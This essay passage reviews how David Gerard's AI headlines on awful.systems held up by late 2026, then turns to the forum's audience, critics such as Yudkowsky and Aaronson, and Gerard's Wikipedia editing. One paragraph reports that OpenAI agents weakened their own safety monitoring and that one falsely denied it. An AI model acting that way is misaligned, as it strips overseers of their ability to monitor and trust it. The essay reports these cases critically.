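More than a year later, leading models still often guess when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. That figure leaves out every question the model got right, so it doesn't mean that 59 percent of all its answers were wrong. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 percent. Gerard's warning was right, but how much a reader should worry now depends heavily on the model.

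Two days after the Canadian story, Gerard posted "UK government productivity not enhanced by Copilot AI", about Microsoft's office assistant. The claim covers only what one employer got from one product, so later progress doesn't make it false. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Most civil servants do neither for a living, and an assistant saves a department little if staff spend the time they gain checking what it wrote. Even so, the headline is a poor guide to what a civil servant could get from the models of late 2026.

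The headline "If AI coding is so good … where are the little apps?", from 9 September 2025, became outdated much faster. The programmer Mike Judge had just made the same argument. He said that if AI made developers so productive, there should be a flood of "shovelware" (cheap, hastily made software), and his data showed none. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of the data stopped in March or April 2025, just when the coding tools "finally became worth a damn".

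Searls was right about the timing. In February, Walker (2026) called the growth in new software "quite a hockey stick" in *The shovelware cometh*, a note on Jerod Santo's article of the same name. Some people were still unconvinced a month later. Conffab's *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) looked for a surplus among new packages for the programming language Python, and pointed out that the question assumes the world wants more software.

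Counting published software also misses programs that people make for themselves, which don't need to go in an app store. In *Software for One*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes using AI to build an iPhone app for finding somewhere to eat near a hotel, which is harder for him because he has coeliac disease. In *The case for making your own apps*, the developer of an app-making tool told Newton about a program that watched its user through a webcam and warned them about bad posture. These are the little apps Gerard was asking about.

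METR's measurements help explain the change. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on harder tasks with checkable answers. A model that fails half the time is not very reliable, so a member who said they had just watched an AI agent wreck a project could also be telling the truth.

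Members had noticed that programmers were starting to use AI tools, and in the Stubsack for the week ending 1 March 2026, BurgersMcSlopshot tried to explain why. Older code generators produce the same output from the same input, but programmers have to think abstractly to use them well. AI tools let programmers skip that thinking, but they then don't know exactly what they will get. Istewart added that users can't open a cloud service to see why it wrote what it did. These complaints are about how people use a tool that works at least some of the time, and they are more useful now than asking where the apps are.

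Gerard made his boldest claim in a headline on 8 June 2025, "'Reasoning' AIs fail hard if they actually have to think", which he explained with the words "Anything outside their training". His main source was *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple. In a Stubsack that month, a member called scruiser complained that people were citing AlphaGeometry, a Google system that solves geometry problems, to rebut the paper. Scruiser correctly noted that a conventional program did most of the proving and the language model only suggested approaches.

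That was a fair point in 2025, but it no longer helps. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* covered results from August 2026, including some on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kakaes also reported that a large language model had found a long-sought structure on the six-dimensional sphere. In 2024 Gerard had written that language models could solve any word problem "as long as they can crib the answer", but these problems had no known answers to crib.

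AI can still be a wasteful way to do an easy job. The programmer Steve Yegge boasted that Gas Town, his system for running many AI agents at once, could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs in about 30 hours. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Corbin replied that an ordinary program in Python, a slow language, needs less than a second. Corbin was right about the waste, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI can solve problems for which nobody has written a program.

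The headline "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet", from 18 September 2025, is the hardest to judge. An AI is scheming if it deceives the people overseeing it to pursue its own aims. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so.

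This was scheming only if the agent weakened its monitoring to hide what it did next, rather than recklessly removing an obstacle to its task. OpenAI said its agents might just have been too persistent, which could be "benign", but that it had no satisfying explanation. So Gerard's headline may still be literally true. But it mocked OpenAI for fighting an imaginary problem, and that joke is much weaker now that an agent has weakened its own monitoring and denied it.

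In August 2025 Gerard also predicted that the AI bubble would last until 2027. That was more cautious than predicting an immediate crash, and it is too early to tell whether he was right.

### Did the mathematics change anyone's mind?

Lagrangeinterpolator is a good person to follow on AI hype because they have the training to judge the results and a low opinion of the companies that produce them. In spring 2026, members discussed OpenAI's instructions to its coding assistant, Codex, which included acting as if it had "a vivid inner life". Lagrangeinterpolator wrote that AI companies were incapable of making a useful, reliable tool, and that all they really had was the ELIZA effect. This effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, is people's tendency to see a mind behind a program's words.

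By July the same member, Lagrangeinterpolator, had looked at three of AI's big mathematical results and did not dispute any of them. Two were counterexamples, and one had a three-page proof using ideas from the 1970s. The member suggested that some famous problems seem harder than they are because nobody happens to find the right approach early on, and their reputation then discourages people from trying. The member also complained that nobody knew how much the companies had spent or what else they had tried, and worried that mathematicians would start paying for AI to prove small steps in their work.

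This argument differed from the one in the spring. A system that occasionally solves a famous problem could still be unreliable, but the ELIZA effect can't produce a correct counterexample. The worry about small steps is partly a matter of taste. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, discusses the mathematician Terence Tao, who looks forward to "big mathematics", in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical grunt work.

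The complaint about hidden failures was reasonable, and OpenAI soon addressed some of it. When it announced its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. In October it posted solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), put the number of problems it had tried at about 4,000. Most attempts therefore failed, but roughly one in eleven produced a solution or progress, which is far too many to explain as a few easy problems that were thought to be hard.

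Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in lagrangeinterpolator's field, as computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). No TechTakes thread about the autumn results has turned up, so it is unclear whether lagrangeinterpolator or anyone else there has changed their mind since July.

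## Who reads it, and what do the people it mocks reply?

Not many people read awful.systems, and most of what outsiders have written about it comes from people it mocks or from their friends.

### About a thousand subscribers

Copies of the forums on other servers display a count of "readers". TechTakes had 1,131 in mid-2024. SneerClub had 969 in the autumn of 2024, 1,166 in the summer of 2025 and 1,247 in April 2026, an increase of just under 30 percent in about a year and a half.

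The "readers" counted here are almost certainly subscribers, so the figure includes people who subscribed and never came back, and leaves out everyone who reads without an account.

Subscriber counts from different Lemmy servers used not to be comparable. Each server counted only the subscribers it had on record, so a forum with 2,190 subscribers on its home server could appear to have 45 on another. In October 2023, Lemmy's *Read community follower count from home instance* (2023) fixed this by making other servers copy the total from the forum's home server. The fix works only on servers that have installed it, but SneerClub's three figures are probably real totals, because they come from three different servers and rise steadily, which separate local counts probably wouldn't do. The servers' copies of the forum also show between 7 and 45 "users here now", but these numbers are much harder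 to interpret because the fix didn't cover counts of activity.

Votes give another rough idea of the audience. A copy from April 2026 lists 25 SneerClub posts going back about four months, with a median score of 17. Two reached 131, including Soyweiser's thread about the attack on Altman's house.

No count of the site's monthly active users has turned up, and the only figure for its Reddit counterpart is old and rough. In a February 2019 blog post, *De-sneering my life*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wondered why "two thousand Redditors" hated him so much.

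Members haven't always wanted a bigger audience. In one thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*, somebody suggested that a clearer sidebar might attract more people. Someone replied, "What, are you trying to *grow the movement* or something?" Another member added, "Eight lives saved per post made", a joke about effective altruists' calculations.

Mentions of the site in the press, books or academic work are very hard to find, but at least one scholar reads it. In mid-2024 a sociologist who studies tech culture and the far right introduced themselves on TechTakes, said they had spent time around SneerClub when it was on Reddit, and mentioned a book in progress.

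### Yudkowsky's theory of sneer clubs

In the comment that gave SneerClub its name, Yudkowsky also explained why he thought such groups form, in a passage that LessWrong Wiki reproduces. He expected them to attract people with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the "Dark Triad" traits. He thought such people find it powerfully rewarding to land a hit on a designated target while others do the same and congratulate them.

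On this theory, a club for sneering attracts bullies whether or not its target deserves it. Yudkowsky is an atheist, but he thought this would be true even of a club for sneering at religious people. He guessed that RationalWiki had started by mocking homeopathy, and that its writers then decided they were clever enough to take on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. His other example was Dark Lord Potter, a forum for Harry Potter fan fiction whose members disliked his popular Harry Potter story. He thought the story's success had threatened their status.

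Yudkowsky marked much of this as guesswork, with phrases like "I suspect" and "I infer". He hadn't measured anyone's personality, and he was explaining why people disliked his own work. But the part about rewards is plausible, and a SneerClub member once made a similar point in another thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*. The member wrote that any forum for mocking a group will attract people who are "just hostile by disposition", however much the group deserves it. The member joked that a forum against libertarians had become one against anybody to the right of Enver Hoxha, Albania's Stalinist dictator, and thought that only strict moderation might prevent this.

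The theory may explain some of SneerClub's tone and how mocking forums pick up new targets. But it can't establish whether a particular sneer is correct, as Yudkowsky's own example of religion shows.

The founders put the passage in their sidebar to tease him, but some LessWrong users read it as a confession. This came up when somebody, as an experiment, asked LessWrong users and SneerClub members what one thing they would tell the other group to bridge the gap between their worldviews. The experimenter asked for earnest answers without jargon, but allowed condescension.

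The discussion went badly on both sides. A moderator shut it down on SneerClub. On LessWrong, one user compared the exercise to asking chimpanzees why they throw dung, and another replied that this was a poor way for LessWrong to distinguish itself from SneerClub. A third quoted SneerClub's sidebar as proof that the forum advertises itself to bullies. A SneerClub moderator explained that the sidebar was quoting Yudkowsky sarcastically, and called the LessWrong users delusional. The user who had quoted the sidebar answered that people who fitted Yudkowsky's description had liked it and adopted it as their flag.

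One user did answer the original question. They wrote that rationalists would look foolish for working everything out from scratch if conventional wisdom were usually right, but that it was embarrassingly wrong in every earlier era, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right. That is a fair reason to question conventional wisdom, but it doesn't show that rationalists are any good at replacing it. The same user said that SneerClub's members care about nothing except status.

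### What Scott Aaronson saw

Aaronson, who works on quantum computing, learned of SneerClub through a link from Scott Alexander and found that he was one of its regular targets. In *Not the critic who counts*, the earlier of his two posts about the forum, he accuses members of using sentences "ripped from context" to make nerds look like right-wing villains. For example, a character in a story by Yudkowsky remarks that another seems to have no reason to be there. Aaronson says sneerers took this to mean that Yudkowsky is a fascist who thinks people unlike himself have no reason to exist.

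Aaronson was annoyed and didn't quote any actual sneers, so it is hard to tell how far he exaggerated. The longest sneer in his post is one he made up, in which somebody takes offence at the remark that it's a nice day outside.

Aaronson more usefully compared SneerClub to RoastMe, another Reddit forum, where people post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them. He noticed that the strangers always manage it, however beautiful or interesting the person is, and he thought SneerClub could do the same to anyone on its list. If a forum can find an insult for anyone, being insulted there is very weak evidence that you did something wrong.

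Aaronson also complained that nobody on SneerClub ever set the personalities aside and asked whether machines vastly smarter than people are possible, and if not, what rules them out. "That never happens," he wrote. In at least one later thread, a member did go through several reasons for doubting AI doom, but only because a visitor choosing a career had asked.

A commenter named Eli Schiff told Aaronson that criticism doesn't have to be constructive, that satire has its place, and that the post was itself a sneer at his critics. Aaronson replied that the danger of criticising a field seriously is that its more thoughtful members want to talk to you, and before long you become one of them, with some unorthodox opinions. He said this was more or less what had happened to him with the rationalists. In June 2025, long after the move to awful.systems, SneerClub members discussed a new post of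 his about being a rationalist under the heading *yes scott we know you are*.

By the time of the 2019 post, Aaronson had stopped reading the forum. He had been spending hours on it every week and lying awake wondering how to make its members hate him less. He concluded that part of him had been looking for proof that society despises people like him, which he could always find on SneerClub. Members had also begged him to stop reading. He said his life was much better since he stopped, and he offered chips and queso in Austin to any member who still had something to say to him.

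The forum had only a couple of thousand subscribers, but Aaronson read it every week, and many of the jokes were about him.

### Former readers and specialists

When the newcomer who had been looking for effective altruism asked what SneerClub was, one member answered "we are jocks who beat up nerds". Another explained that the joke mocked rationalists for seeing their critics as jocks, and that most members were nerds themselves. A computer scientist in the same thread said that much of their disgust came from Yudkowsky's "butchering of my field".

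Another member thought that experts join because they get fed up with amateurs explaining their subjects to them. A Marxist member suggested that Marxists tend to have a bad time arguing with rationalists, look them up, and end up at SneerClub.

Both explanations are sensible, and both imply that the forum draws people who have had bad experiences with rationalists. Anyone who read Slate Star Codex, enjoyed it and moved on has little reason to join. Members may know a great deal about the worst of the movement without a good idea of how typical it is. One person who had visited several times called the forum "just a circlejerk" that had taught them nothing.

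### "Sneer club, not debate club"

Race scientists are banned without exception, but the sidebar allows some debate: "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate."

The best defence of that ban comes from a commenter on Aaronson's 2019 post, whom Aaronson addressed as Sad anon. Sad anon had spent over two years in the Culture War thread, where readers of Alexander's blog argued on Reddit about race, gender and immigration. Sad anon believed in arguing calmly with white nationalists and had done so there. "We lost that debate," Sad anon wrote, because the other side had more people and unlimited time. Liberals with better things to do drifted away, which left the rest even more outnumbered. By then Sad anon was reading SneerClub for relief.

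Aaronson had looked through the thread himself. He agreed that it contained appalling comments, but said that as often as not somebody had calmly answered them, and he wanted to preserve the few places where that still happened. Another commenter pointed out that most of the forum's users leaned left in surveys. Sad anon replied that a survey of users doesn't show who writes the comments people read. If 70 left-wing users write one comment each and 30 right-wing users write ten each, a mostly left-wing forum produces 300 right-wing comments and 70 left-wing ones. The arithmetic is correct, but Sad anon's only evidence that this had happened was some hand-picked threads and a survey about comments on Alexander's blog rather than on the forum.

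Alexander had by then asked the moderators to close the thread, and it moved to a new forum, The Motte. Aaronson was one of many friends who had urged him to cut his ties with the thread, and was pleased that sneerers had lost a "golden weapon". That is some evidence that the mockery had an effect, although Aaronson was also giving his friend ordinary advice about his reputation. A user on The Motte asked in *Small-Scale Question Sunday for November 20, 2022* whether SneerClub's members were "just failed rationalists", and someone directed the user to the sidebar.

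Sad anon's experience is a good reason for moderators to throw out white nationalists. The person most willing to keep going often wins an argument on an open forum, but a moderator can delete posts instead of arguing. That experience is a much weaker reason to discourage debate in general, because most people who disagree with SneerClub aren't white nationalists.

Members correct each other. In one archived thread, after two people dismissed cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, another explained that it isn't complete nonsense. Very fast cooling prevents ice crystals from forming and already works for sperm and eggs. Nobody can yet cool a whole brain that fast, and the chemicals that might make up for slower cooling tend to be toxic. Elsewhere in the thread, someone objected to the comparison between rationalism and Christianity, arguing that the idea of things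 developing towards a goal goes back to Plato and Aristotle.

These corrections came up in friendly conversation. A LessWrong user who made the same point about cryonics could easily seem to be trying to start a debate, and a commenter on Aaronson's post complained that SneerClub deletes people who argue back. The forum is therefore better at catching mistakes that some of its members already recognise than mistakes they all share, which an outsider would be most likely to notice.

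### David Gerard and Wikipedia

The rationalists' most serious accusation is about Gerard's editing of Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. It is the most serious because the article can reach far more people than SneerClub, which has 1,247 subscribers. Most of the disputed edits were made between 2014 and 2021, before awful.systems existed, and nobody has shown that SneerClub's members organised them.

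The fullest account is TracingWoodgrains's *Reliable Sources*, a very long essay based on interviews and Wikipedia's public edit history. TracingWoodgrains admits to not being "a disinterested observer", having followed and admired several of the writers involved for years. Gerard has been a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia since 2004 and has made more than 200,000 edits. He also wrote over three thousand mostly friendly comments on LessWrong before leaving in 2014.

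According to the essay, Gerard then became the main editor of Wikipedia's article on LessWrong and used the position to emphasise the site's most embarrassing associations. One was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who didn't help to create it. A LessWrong user later recalled reading the Wikipedia article early on and getting the impression that the site was oddly preoccupied with the basilisk. A friend of theirs had decided, apparently from the same article, that everyone on LessWrong was an idiot.

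The other association was with neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement that formed around Curtis Yarvin's blog. TracingWoodgrains has some strong evidence here. In 2016 Gerard said he had spent six months researching, editing and helping to publicise *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book by his friend Elizabeth Sandifer. Adam Riggio, whom TracingWoodgrains describes as a friend of a friend, wrote an essay about the book. Gerard then cited that essay in the Wikipedia article to support the connection between LessWrong and neoreaction. A reader who checked the footnote would have taken the essay for independent confirmation, although Gerard had helped produce the book it was about.

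Gerard had also added to the article that fewer than 2 percent of LessWrong's users called themselves neoreactionaries in a survey. He later removed this figure, though it was the only one readers could have used to judge how big the connection was.

TracingWoodgrains accepts that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on LessWrong, and that a man who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute became one, but says that the two groups mostly disliked each other. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay thought that this understated the link, and that the groups had since grown closer in person, citing the Manifest conference and an afterparty of Yarvin's. The dispute is over how strong the connection was, and an encyclopedia can mislead readers about that even if everything it prints is true.

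In June 2020 Alexander announced that Cade Metz of *The New York Times* was going to publish his real name, which he wanted to keep from his patients. Gerard began editing Wikipedia's article about Alexander the next day, and repeatedly restored a reference to an academic paper that Alexander had published under his real name. After the *Times* article came out in February 2021, Gerard wrote that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material". He believed he could see traces of it in the article, but Metz had other sources, so Gerard may have overestimated his influence.

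Other editors complained that Gerard had a conflict of interest. He told them to "Stop casting aspersions" and asked for proof from his conduct on Wikipedia itself. They voted to ban him from editing about Alexander. TracingWoodgrains implies that the ban kept him away from the LessWrong article as well. In 2013 Wikipedia's arbitration committee had already admonished him for locking the article on Chelsea Manning under her new name during a dispute, and had restricted his use of administrator's tools on pages about trans issues.

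Gerard declined to comment for the essay, saying he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time and that its author could surely put something together from public records. Readers can check the edits and their dates in those records, but they can't check his reasons in the same way. Several LessWrong users, none of them obviously fond of Gerard, thought the essay's account of his psychology went well beyond its evidence.
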